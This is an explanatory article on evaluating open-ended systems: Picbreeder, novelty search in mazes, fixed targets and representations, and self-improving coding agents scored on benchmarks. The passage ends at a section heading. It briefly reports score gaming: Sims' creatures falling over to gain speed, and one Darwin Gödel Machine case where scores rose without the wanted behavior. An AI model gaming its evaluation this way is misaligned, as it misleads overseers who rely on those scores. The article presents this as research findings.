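# Why open-ended AI systems are hard to evaluate against fixed objectives, and what has been proposed instead

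## Open-ended systems and what it means to score one

An open-ended system is a process that keeps producing new and interesting things and has no built-in endpoint. Biological evolution is the usual example and human technology is another. For some decades, researchers have tried to build software with the same property. Such software is hard to evaluate because people ordinarily judge a program against a goal or a set of tests chosen beforehand, and nobody can list in advance what an open-ended system will produce. A score fixed before the run may therefore miss the best results. If the score also determines what the system works on next, it may lead the system away from those results altogether.

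Biological evolution is the benchmark for open-ended systems. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate of about a trillion species of microbes alone. Most scientists regard evolution as open-ended because the mechanisms that produced these species over some four billion years are, as far as anyone knows, still at work. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) compares life on Earth to a single run of an algorithm that never seems to finish. Programmers' evolutionary algorithms copy candidate solutions with random changes and keep the better ones. When that essay was published, most of them ran for a couple of days and then settled on a solution or got stuck.

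Human technology is better documented. In *Invention as a combinatorial process*, Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) studied United States patents from 1790 to 2010 using the codes that patent examiners assign to classify what is new in each invention. Some 77 percent of patents carry two or more codes. New codes appeared much more slowly after about 1870, but new combinations of codes did not slow. Over the whole period, roughly 60 percent of new patents combined codes in a way that no earlier patent had. Examiners can add a code when the existing ones fail to capture an invention, and the patent office then reclassifies older patents to match. The steady rate therefore depends on codes that people kept revising and applying to earlier patents, because a list fixed in 1790 would have lacked codes for most later inventions.

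To be open-ended, a process must be able to keep accumulating improvements without reaching a limit. Humpback whale songs grow more complex as they spread between groups, and leafcutter ants have handed down their fungus for millions of years. The anthropologist Thomas Morgan hypothesizes that such animal traditions run into limits and halt, whereas human culture "never has to stop" (ASU News, *What makes human culture unique?*, 2024).

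### From artificial life to AI agents

The term comes from artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes by building them in software, hardware or chemistry. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) traces the phrase "open-ended evolution" to work by Lindgren in 1991 and Thomas Ray in 1996. By 2000, Mark Bedau and colleagues had made the open-ended evolution of life one of the field's grand challenges. In a typical experiment, programs or simulated creatures competed and reproduced in a virtual world, such as Ray's Tierra, while researchers observed how long new kinds kept appearing and tried to learn why they stopped.

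Open-endedness has been hard to measure from the start. In 1992 Bedau proposed "activity statistics" to measure it, and Geb, a world created by Alastair Channon, later passed this test at its highest level. Stanley and colleagues recall that this satisfied few people, because observers of these worlds saw creatures learning to chase each other or grow faster, but little else of interest. Researchers also disagreed about the definition. Some required an endless supply of new forms, while others required complexity that can grow without limit. Participants at a workshop in York concluded that there are several kinds of open-ended evolution and no simple single test for them.

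Researchers then began to drop the word "evolution". Packard and colleagues speak of open-endedness in any form, because a process can keep creating without being biological, or even Darwinian. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, brought the idea into mainstream AI research at Google DeepMind, with a formal definition that requires a system's output to be both novel and learnable for some observer. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) argues for training AI agents on an unending stream of generated challenges instead of hand-designed tasks. *TerraLingua* (2026) applies the term to a population of language-model agents that live, reproduce and die on a grid, leaving texts that later agents can build on. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) traces the idea from artificial evolution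 to self-improving agents and automated science.

Works such as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) and *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) also use "open-ended" for questions and tasks with many acceptable outcomes, but grading free-form answers is a separate subject.

### Picbreeder

Evolution is too large to experiment on, so researchers have often studied Picbreeder instead, a website where visitors bred new images from one another's. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) gives the site's opening date as 1 August 2007. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) dates the launch to 2008 and the end to around 2016. The later paper uses a record of 9,758 published images and their ancestry.

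Each image on the site came from a small network of mathematical functions. For each point, the network took in the horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the center, passed them through functions such as sines and bell curves, and output a hue, saturation and brightness. Bell curves tend to give mirrored shapes and sines give repeated ones, so even random networks produced images with some structure, though they were seldom recognizable. The site's evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, started with very small networks and added functions and connections over the generations, which let the pictures grow more intricate.

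A visitor saw 15 images at a time and picked the ones they liked. The program then mutated and mixed the networks of the chosen images to make the next 15. After any number of rounds, the visitor could publish one image to the site. Anyone else could then "branch" it, which meant starting their own session from a copy of its network. The original stayed on the site, and any number of people could branch it.

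Branching solved the problem of user fatigue. People who breed images alone usually tire after 10 or 20 generations, and the average published image on Picbreeder came from a session of only about 20. But that image had about 151 generations behind it, because it built on the work of a chain of earlier users. By August 2010 the site held more than 7,500 images, and 88 percent of them were branches of another image.

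Picbreeder let each visitor follow their own taste down a separate branch, so visitors did not have to agree on what they were looking for. An earlier site, the Living Image Project, pooled its visitors' votes to choose the parents of each generation, and it got through 25 generations in 14 months and 8,346 votes. Earle and colleagues show a Picbreeder image of a car whose published ancestors include a face, an eye and a frog, and whoever bred the face was probably not trying to make a car.

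Picbreeder is a limited example of open-endedness. It ran for less than a decade, most visitors only browsed, and one enthusiast published over 2,500 images, about a third of those counted in 2010. It is useful to researchers because its whole history survives, so they can trace which images led to which.

### Artifacts, objectives and interest

An *artifact* is anything the system produces that an evaluator can inspect. On Picbreeder it was an image; elsewhere it may be a program, a task, an agent or a theory. The *archive* is the stored collection of past artifacts, used as a source for new ones or as a basis for comparison. A *lineage* is an artifact's chain of ancestors, such as the face, eye and frog that preceded the car. The *evaluator* is whatever judges the artifacts: a formula, a test suite, a model or, on Picbreeder, a person.

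Most software development also relies on a fixed objective and a benchmark, neither of which Picbreeder had. A *fixed objective* is a function that scores each artifact. The designers choose it before the run and never revise it. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule for comparing systems.

*Interestingness* is harder to define. It means the worth of a new artifact beyond its being different, as some evaluator judges it. A definition of open-endedness needs some such criterion because difference alone is easy to produce. A program that colors every pixel at random will almost never repeat a picture or draw anything recognizable. Packard and colleagues discuss a very simple model by Hintze that keeps generating new entities that are statistically much the same. They concede that "interesting" is vague and subjective, and would like to replace it. One candidate comes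 from a study of patents by Bedau and others, which counts a new cluster of inventions as interesting if a learning algorithm, running alongside the data, detects it as statistically significant. This can be measured, but a statistically significant cluster can still be useless. Stanley and colleagues suspect that some subjectivity will remain under any method. For example, gears on a bicycle look like an innovation only where there are hills and people who want to climb them.

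Any evaluator's verdicts can lose their meaning once a system starts to optimize for them. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the testing of language models, gives the common wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes an example from the 1990s, when Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move fast, hoping for clever limbs or a snake-like wriggle. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid, and gained speed by falling over. Speed is a fair sign of walking as long as nothing selects for speed. Selecting for it produced falling instead, because a tall body is easier for evolution to find than a working leg.

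### Three jobs for a measure

Goodhart's law applies to measures that influence the system, and not every measure does. Researchers can use a measure to steer the search by selecting which artifacts have descendants. They can also use one to score a finished run and compare its archive with another, or to check whether a run is still innovating or has begun to repeat itself.

On Picbreeder, visitors' choices guided the breeding of images. Earle and colleagues repeated the experiment with vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text, in place of the visitors. After each run, they scored the archive against a list of 1,824 object names by measuring how close the nearest image came to each name. The list played no part in the breeding. *TerraLingua* requires this separation between evaluation and the system being evaluated. Its evaluator, a language-model "AI Anthropologist",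 reads the logs and texts that the agents leave and feeds nothing back to them, on the grounds that judgments that guide a system also alter the behavior under study.

The ratings on Picbreeder show how a measure can suit one purpose and fail at another. Visitors could rate any published image, and the site listed as "top-rated" those with at least three ratings and an average of 3.0 or more. The number of top-rated images, 763 in 2010, is a reasonable score for the archive because it counts the images that several people looked at and liked. Secretan and colleagues report that a top-rated image had on average 0.37 children that were also top-rated, so about 280 top-rated images had a top-rated parent. Most of the other 480 or so descended from images that visitors had rated lower or barely rated, and the rest began from scratch. If the site had let only top-rated images breed, it would have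 removed the starting point for hundreds of its best-liked pictures.

Some evidence supports the other side. The average image had only 0.09 top-rated children, a quarter of the figure for top-rated images, and Secretan and colleagues argue that this justifies promoting the popular images, provided the site keeps all the rest. But the front page showed the top-rated images to everybody, and about four times as many users branched them (1.09 per image, against 0.27 for the average image). Their advantage may owe as much to that exposure as to any greater promise in the images themselves.

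Ratings would do no better at showing whether the site's breeders were still innovating. Among rated images, the number of generations behind a picture had almost no correlation with its average rating (0.088), so visitors liked early, simple pictures about as much as later, more elaborate ones. One would therefore expect a flat average whether the breeders were making new kinds of pictures or repeating old ones. Counting the images doesn't help either, because the total rises at the same rate even when the images repeat. In the rerun with AI models, every session ended with one publication, so 2,000 sessions always produced 2,000 images, but Earle and colleagues found that agents with little memory of their earlier steps often published the same image, or slight variations on it, dozens of times.

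## How a fixed target can mislead a search

A score can measure closeness to a goal exactly and still lead a search away from it. Suppose a program evolves neural networks to steer a robot through a maze. After each trial, it measures the straight-line distance from the robot to the exit, and it breeds from the networks whose robots stopped nearest. If a dead end runs up to the wall beside the exit, robots that drive into it score well. The real route first leads away from the exit, so a robot that gets only partway along it scores worse than one sitting in the dead end. The program therefore discards networks that have begun to find the route and keeps breeding those that get stuck.

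Researchers call an objective *deceptive* when the score falls or stays flat along the path to the goal. The robots partway down the corridor are *stepping stones*, artifacts that lead to a later success without resembling it or scoring well. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) compare deception to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get out, you have to push them together, which at first seems to trap them more firmly.

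Programmers already had ways to reduce the problem, such as keeping the population varied or setting a series of increasingly difficult tasks. Lehman and Stanley object that the same misleading score still guides the search when the population is varied, and that a series of tasks works only if somebody knows the right intermediate steps beforehand.

### Novelty search

Their alternative, *novelty search*, rewards robots for doing something that earlier robots have not done. It does not use the distance to the exit to choose parents.

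The designers first choose a behavior description, a list of numbers that records what a robot did. In the maze, Lehman and Stanley used the two coordinates of where the robot stopped. Two robots that stop in the same spot therefore count as the same, whatever route they took.

The program then compares each new robot with the current population and with an archive of past robots. The novelty of a robot with behavior x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbors:

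ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k behaviors closest to x, and the designers set k by trial and error. In the maze, "dist" is the squared straight-line distance between two stopping points.

For example, let k be 3. One robot stops in the dead end, 8 units from the exit, and its nearest neighbors are 1, 1 and 2 units away. Its novelty is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. Another robot stops in a little-visited corridor, 40 units from the exit, and its nearest neighbors are 4, 5 and 7 units away. Its novelty is (16 + 25 + 49)/3 = 30. The robot in the corridor therefore scores higher on novelty, although the one in the dead end scores higher on closeness to the exit.

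The robots with the highest novelty reproduce, with mutations, as in any evolutionary algorithm. A robot whose novelty exceeds a threshold also enters the archive. If the threshold were 10, the robot in the corridor would enter and the one in the dead end would not. Once several robots have stopped in the corridor, another that stops there gets a low novelty score, and a robot has to go farther to get a high one. The program still checks whether any robot has reached the exit, but only to decide when to end the run.

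### Results in mazes and in walking

Lehman and Stanley used NEAT, the algorithm behind Picbreeder, to evolve robots that navigate mazes, and varied only the rule for choosing parents. They ran each rule 40 times on a medium maze and 40 times on a harder, more deceptive one, testing up to 250,000 robots per run. A robot succeeded if it stopped within five units of the exit.

| Maze | Parents chosen by | Runs solved (of 40) | Average robots tested before success |
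|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Closeness to exit | 40 | 56,334 |
| Medium | Novelty | 40 | 18,274 |
| Medium | Chance | 21 | – |
| Hard | Closeness to exit | 3 | – |
| Hard | Novelty | 39 | 35,109 |
| Hard | Chance | 4 | – |

In the hard maze, choosing the robots closest to the exit worked no better than choosing at random. Another researcher, Mouret, had replicated the maze results by 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm.

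Novelty search still requires its designers to decide in advance which differences count. Lehman and Stanley tested how much this choice matters in the hard maze. Describing each robot by 200 positions along its route (400 numbers) did not significantly slow the search. Rounding the stopping points to a grid also did little harm until the grid was very coarse. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. That description treats a robot in the dead end the same as one equally far from the exit in the correct corridor, so once robots have filled the dead end, reaching that part of the corridor no longer counts as new.

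A common objection is that novelty search will fail where there are too many things to do. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, so that robots could drive off into empty space, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. A robot outside the maze can always stop somewhere new by setting off at a slightly different angle, without getting any better at following corridors. The test with 400 numbers suggests that a large space is not enough to cause this failure. It happens when useless differences are easy to produce and never run out. Selecting for closeness to the exit did not solve the problem either, succeeding in 2 of 100 runs.

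The same comparison on a two-legged walking robot gave novelty search a smaller advantage. The robot had 15 simulated seconds to walk, and its only sensors reported whether each foot was touching the ground. Novelty search used the position of the robot's center of mass at every second, while the other method rewarded the distance covered. Over 50 runs of each method, the walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 meters on average and 13.7 at best, compared with 2.88 and 6.8 for the other method. More than 40 percent of the runs that rewarded distance settled on gaits of fewer than four steps. Novelty search had more information, but Lehman and Stanley argue that a distance score could not have used the extra positions without favoring one style of walking. They also deny that novelty search is better in general, and suggest using an ordinary objective to refine what it finds.

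### Picbreeder images as targets

Lehman and Stanley built their mazes to be deceptive, so their results cannot show how often deception arises elsewhere. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) used targets that nobody had designed to be deceptive. They took six grayscale images that Picbreeder's visitors had bred and made each one the target of a search using the same algorithm and kind of network that had produced it.

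A program chose the parents instead of visitors, by comparing each candidate's pixel brightness, and the changes in brightness between neighboring pixels, with the target's. Each generation had 150 images instead of Picbreeder's 15, and each run lasted up to 30,000 generations. Woolley and Stanley made 20 runs per target. In the table, "connections" are the links in the network that produces the image, and the figures for new runs are averages over the successful ones.

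| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Connections on Picbreeder | Successful new runs (of 20) | Generations in new runs | Connections in new runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 5 | 14 | 3,774 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 7 | 11 | 3,500 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 16 | 1 | 4,840 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 12 | 0 | – | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 75 | 0 | – | – |
| Skull | 74 | 57 | 0 | – | – |

The images' ancestry explains much of the failure. The skull's ancestors look like a crescent, a donut and a dish, and for about seven generations the eye's ancestors look nothing like an eye. A program that selects for resemblance discards such images. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would make this worse by penalizing those ancestors more heavily. They also tested whether their measure could guide a search at all. When they supplied the right network layout for the simplest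 image and left the program to adjust five connection strengths, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

Even in the successful runs, the networks for the two simplest images had about four times as many connections as the originals. Woolley and Stanley attribute this to the score rewarding small local repairs, each of which adds a little structure to the network.

The program had a harder task than the visitors in this comparison. Visitors could accept any appealing image that came up, whereas the program had to match one picture, the skull, that Woolley and Stanley picked afterwards. The skull had appeared once among thousands of images, and they say a person would find it virtually impossible to breed it again from scratch. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an algorithm can miss a given target and still be capable of impressive work, but weaker evidence that somebody who wants a skull should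 stop aiming for one. In line with the first point, Woolley and Stanley propose judging evolutionary algorithms by the variety of their discoveries instead of by how reliably they reach one objective.

### The argument of *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*

Stanley and Lehman extended these findings to invention and discovery in general in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. The argument has four premises:

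1. Reaching an ambitious goal takes a series of stepping stones.
2. The stepping stones seldom resemble the goal, so a score for closeness to the goal does not reward them.
3. Nobody can identify them beforehand.
4. A search that keeps whatever is new or interesting will collect many stepping stones, and some of them will lead to great things.

The conclusion is that the more ambitious a goal is, the less it helps to aim at it. In slides for a 2014 workshop, Stanley proposed that a search should collect stepping stones without aiming for a particular destination.

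The need for stepping stones is the easiest premise to accept. Most images on Picbreeder were developed from earlier ones, and most patents combine existing kinds of technology. But the need for stepping stones is not enough to argue against objectives, because the score can rise at every step toward a goal, even when there are many steps.

Whether a fixed target misleads a search therefore depends largely on whether the stepping stones resemble the goal, which varies by problem. In the medium maze, selecting for closeness to the exit was slower than novelty search but succeeded every time. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* claims more broadly that a more ambitious objective gives a less informative gradient, so changes in the score are less useful for choosing a direction. The Picbreeder targets fit this claim only loosely. The program matched the eye once but never matched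 the warp, even though the eye had taken visitors 12 generations, compared with five for the warp, and had a larger network.

People often know some of the stepping stones beforehand. Lehman and Stanley note that most researchers who evolve walking robots build in symmetry or a regular rhythm, or start the robot on an easier task. This works because people already know a good deal about walking, but they know much less about how to reach something that nobody has come close to making. The premise that stepping stones can't be identified beforehand is more plausible in those cases, but it is also hard to test, because people can list the stepping stones only after someone has reached the goal.

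An undirected search failed to collect useful stepping stones in the maze without outer walls, contrary to the claim that it would. It did better on Picbreeder, but there people with some taste chose the images. Famous accidental discoveries are also a biased sample, because nobody records the aimless searches that found nothing. As one remedy, Lehman and Stanley suggest letting an artifact reproduce only if it meets some minimal requirement, much as an organism must survive long enough to breed.

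Despite these objections, breeding only from the candidates closest to the goal can work worse than ignoring the goal when a problem is deceptive. But having a target may not be what causes the harm. Earle and colleagues report that Gaier and colleagues (2019) had more success evolving Picbreeder images as targets when they added a search that keeps many different kinds of solution. The target was as fixed as before, so at least part of the harm had come from discarding everything that did not yet resemble it.

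Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, can reproduce the images almost perfectly. It calculates how a small change in each connection would affect the total error, then adjusts all the connections together to reduce the error. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used it to copy Picbreeder's skull, a butterfly and an apple in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Woolley and Stanley's program had failed to reproduce two of these subjects in every run. Whether a target is deceptive therefore depends on both the target and the search method.

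Whether a search reaches its target can also depend on the network's layout. When Kumar and colleagues kept the skull network's original sparse layout but started with random weights, gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts. It succeeded after they rearranged the layout into regular layers, with each neuron linked to every neuron in the next layer.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

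Kumar and colleagues then had two networks for each picture, one bred by Picbreeder's visitors and one trained by gradient descent to reproduce the picture. Each neuron outputs a number for every point in the picture, so the researchers could draw any neuron's activity as an image.

In the bred skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's neurons show irregular patterns, and the two sides match only in the final output.

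The bred and trained networks also responded differently to changes in a single connection. In the bred networks, changing one connection opened the skull's mouth, changing another made the skull wink, and changing another swung the apple's stem around the top of the fruit. In the trained skull network, such changes almost always broke the symmetry and smeared the picture.

Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the similarity between the two sides, through several unconnected mechanisms. It is entangled because features that should vary separately, such as the apple's stem and its body, change together. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, in which the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They hypothesize that training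 toward a single fixed objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations, even in large language models, and that this may limit generalization, creativity and further learning.

A test of outputs cannot detect the difference. Comparing the two skulls pixel by pixel gives both networks nearly the same score, and a longer test of the same kind would not help because this one already covers the whole picture. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues more generally that two representations can agree on everything an observer sees and still differ once somebody intervenes on them. This matters for an open-ended system because it builds later artifacts from earlier ones. A small change often turns the bred skull into another usable face but usually damages the trained one. Self-modifying coding agents raise a similar problem when their test scores fail to predict how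 good their descendants will be.

A layer's activity might be orderly in some combination of neurons even if each neuron looks messy by itself, so Kumar and colleagues recombined the activity along its main directions of variation. They also shifted many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered in both tests. The researchers chose which examples of single-connection changes to print, but released the full set. They also cite a wider study, *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, 2017), which found that separate controls for meaningful features were common in Picbreeder's networks.

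The cause of the difference is less certain. The bred networks had no overall target, but they also started very small and grew gradually, and people chose every parent. Symmetry appeared in the skull's lineage between generations 20 and 36, long before the skull itself, and later images inherited it. Woolley and Stanley's experiment used the same algorithm as Picbreeder but with a target, and it produced oversized networks, which suggests that the target matters. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet understands how much the gradual growth contributes.

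Kumar and colleagues argue about large language models mainly by analogy and from scattered errors. GPT-3, for example, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. They concede that GPT-4 may have acquired a single method of addition, or may just have seen enough examples to cover more cases.

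In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) later tested whether the internal differences have consequences. They repeatedly retrained networks on one part of a picture, for instance to open and close the skull's mouth, and measured the damage to the rest of the picture. Over 30 cycles, the bred networks preserved the rest better than the trained ones. But both kinds deteriorated badly when the new target was a skull with an X painted on one side.

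Most of the targets came from adjusting the bred networks' own connections, which could have favored those networks. The advantage also held for two targets made with an image-editing model (a skull with a smaller nose and one with a different open mouth), although some others made this way worked less well. So the orderly networks adapt better to changes that suit their structure, but not to every change.

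Such order may not require an open-ended search. In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, trained a network to draw the butterfly while a second network tried to compress and reconstruct its neurons' activity. The training penalized activity that the second network could not reconstruct. The resulting neurons showed visibly more regular patterns than those from ordinary gradient descent, while the picture stayed nearly the same. In a separate test on modular division, where whole numbers wrap around to zero after 96, the fastest version of the method needed about one-twelfth as many training steps before the network could solve problems it had not seen. The butterfly was a fixed target throughout, which suggests that the disorder Kumar and colleagues found comes from scoring only the output, not from having a target.

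## Self-improving coding agents scored on fixed benchmarks

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. Because the agent is code, it can edit its own source files, and it might keep improving this way with no set endpoint. To tell good changes from bad ones, most researchers have scored each new version on a fixed benchmark.

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* proposed a stricter requirement: a program rewrites itself only after it proves that the change will increase its expected success. Such proofs are almost never available in practice. A new testing tool, for example, may help an agent in one setting and hinder it in another, and the only way to find out is to try it. Later systems kept the name "Gödel machine" but replaced the proofs with tests.

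### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with one simple agent. It had a tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. The language model inside it never changed, so the agent could improve only the code around the model, such as its prompts, tools and sequence of steps. A run made 80 attempts at a new agent, and each attempt had three steps:

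1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a benchmark task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks and, if it can still edit code, about 50 more. It enters the archive if it runs and can edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

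The choice of parent depends on the share of tasks an agent solves, α, and on how many working children it already has, n. Each agent gets a weight:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves 50 percent of the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves only 30 percent but has no children gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be picked. Agents with low scores always keep some chance of selection, because they may lead to better agents later.

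The best agent solved 50.0 percent of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of reported problems from real Python projects, compared with 20.0 percent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the figure rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Among other things, the agents had learned to edit part of a file instead of overwriting it, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

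Zhang and colleagues also ran versions that lacked one part of the design. The Polyglot figures here come from the smaller set of tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always branches from the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
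| No archive, branches from the latest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the system barely improved, because one bad change handicapped every later version. Always branching from the top scorer worked better, but still scored about ten points below the full system on SWE-bench. In the full run, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, so a search that branched only from the top scorer would not have built on either.

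The comparison is not perfectly even, because a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while the version without an archive and the one in which the original agent made every change each cost about $10,000. On Polyglot, however, three full runs averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain the lead.

The Polyglot figures also show how selection can inflate a score. The best agent solved 38.0 percent of the tasks used to select it, but 30.7 percent of the full benchmark. The original agent scored almost the same on both (14.0 and 14.2 percent), so the full benchmark was not noticeably harder. About 7 of the 24 points gained on the smaller set therefore seem to come from fitting those particular tasks.

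Other tests suggest that much of the remaining improvement was general. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the original agent solved 19.0 percent. The agent evolved on Polyglot carried over less well, beating the original agent on Polyglot by only about one percentage point with two other language models. In one case, Zhang and colleagues also saw scores rise without any improvement in the behavior they wanted.

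Agents can also exhaust a benchmark's tasks. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming tools, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, the version that the Darwin machine used. At that level, the selection formula would hardly distinguish between agents. An agent with no children gets a weight of 0.982 if it solves 90 percent of the tasks and 0.989 if it solves 95 percent. An agent with a perfect score cannot become a parent, because the program selects only from agents that still have tasks to solve. The benchmark therefore gives the process an endpoint, even though the agents could still change in many ways.

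### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Darwin machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at improving its own code. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2025) argues that this assumption is often wrong. A change that helps with current tasks may make the code harder to build on, and later improvements may become easier after a change that brings no immediate gain.

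They therefore judge an agent by its *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent's *clade metaproductivity* is the expected performance of the best agent that its clade will contain when the search ends. Nobody can know this during the run, so the program estimates it by pooling the test results so far:

estimated value = tasks passed by the whole clade / tasks attempted by the whole clade

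For example, suppose that agents A and B each have two children, and that every agent has attempted 20 tasks.

| Agent | Its own passes | Its children's passes | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 (60%) | 5 of 20 and 4 of 20 | 21 of 60 (35%) |
| B | 8 of 20 (40%) | 11 of 20 and 11 of 20 | 30 of 60 (50%) |

A is the top scorer in the family, but both of its children score much lower, while both of B's children score higher than B. A method that always branches from the top scorer would choose A again, and the Darwin machine's formula would make A 2.7 times as likely as B to be the next parent. On the pooled results, B ranks above A. B's children, at 55 percent, rank higher still, because an agent without children counts as a clade of one. The Darwin machine would also be more likely to pick either of them than A, because its formula gives extra weight to agents without children.

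To choose which agent to branch from, the Huxley machine draws a random number for each agent from a distribution around its pooled success rate and picks the agent with the highest draw, which isn't always the one with the highest estimate. The distribution is wider for agents with few results. The Huxley machine also separates testing from branching. The Darwin machine gives each working new agent a full batch of tests, while the Huxley machine tests one agent on one task at a time and can drop an agent that keeps failing. The number of agents grows roughly as the number of tests to the power of 0.6, which gives about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

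To check whether pooled results are a better guide, Wang and colleagues recorded the best score among each agent's descendants in the finished family trees. They then calculated how strongly each method's estimates correlated with those scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. They left an agent's own results out of the pooled estimate, along with the branch containing its best descendant, so that the estimate could not include the score it was being compared with. The Self-Improving Coding Agent in the table is an earlier system guided by benchmark scores. The weighted figures count estimates based on more tests more heavily.

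| Method | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

An agent's own score carries only a little information about its descendants. Pooled results were more informative in every column, though their advantage on SWE-bench is small without the weighting.

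The gains were modest. All three methods began with an agent that solved 40 percent of 60 tasks selected from SWE-bench. After 800 tests, the Huxley machine's best agent solved 56.7 percent and the Darwin machine's 53.3 percent, a difference of two tasks. The Huxley machine had a clearer advantage in computing time, using 517 processor-hours to the Darwin machine's 1,231, although some of the difference came from running tests and modifications in parallel. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the Huxley machine's agent improved from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. It also improved from 34.8 to 40.1 percent on tasks it had never seen from a related benchmark.

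Clade metaproductivity makes a benchmark less deceptive because a low-scoring agent can earn credit through its descendants, but that credit still comes only from passing the same tasks. Wang and colleagues prove that a program with access to exact values of clade metaproductivity could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's machine, provided that only the final agent's performance on the tasks matters. The proof therefore assumes a fixed objective. A new agent also has no descendants whose results can be pooled, so any hidden promise it has does not raise its estimate above its own score.

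### Beyond coding

Coding tasks and self-improvement require similar skills, because a coding agent improves itself by editing its own code. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not get better at that editing as a result. The Darwin Gödel Machine also depends on human-written instructions for proposing improvements to coding agents, and the agents cannot change those instructions.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes into one program that could edit both. They tried it on two further problems, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot while it learns to move. During the search the robot had to walk, and in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. The table gives each method's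 median score on the final tests over five runs.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin machine adapted by hand to each problem | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, improvement procedure frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The self-improvement loop also extends beyond coding, and the archive matters there too. But the rise from zero on paper decisions exaggerates the progress, because the starting agent scored zero only by answering in the wrong format. The lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant, so the main benefit is that no one had to adapt the system by hand.

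Some of what the programs learned about improving themselves carried over to a new subject. Hyperagents from the runs on papers and robots were much better than the starting agent at producing graders for Olympiad mathematics, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part that proposes changes. But each of these problems had its own benchmark. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that results on fixed sets of tasks, with a frozen language model and fixed rules for testing, do not show that improvement is unbounded or self-accelerating.

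### Revising the evaluator during the run

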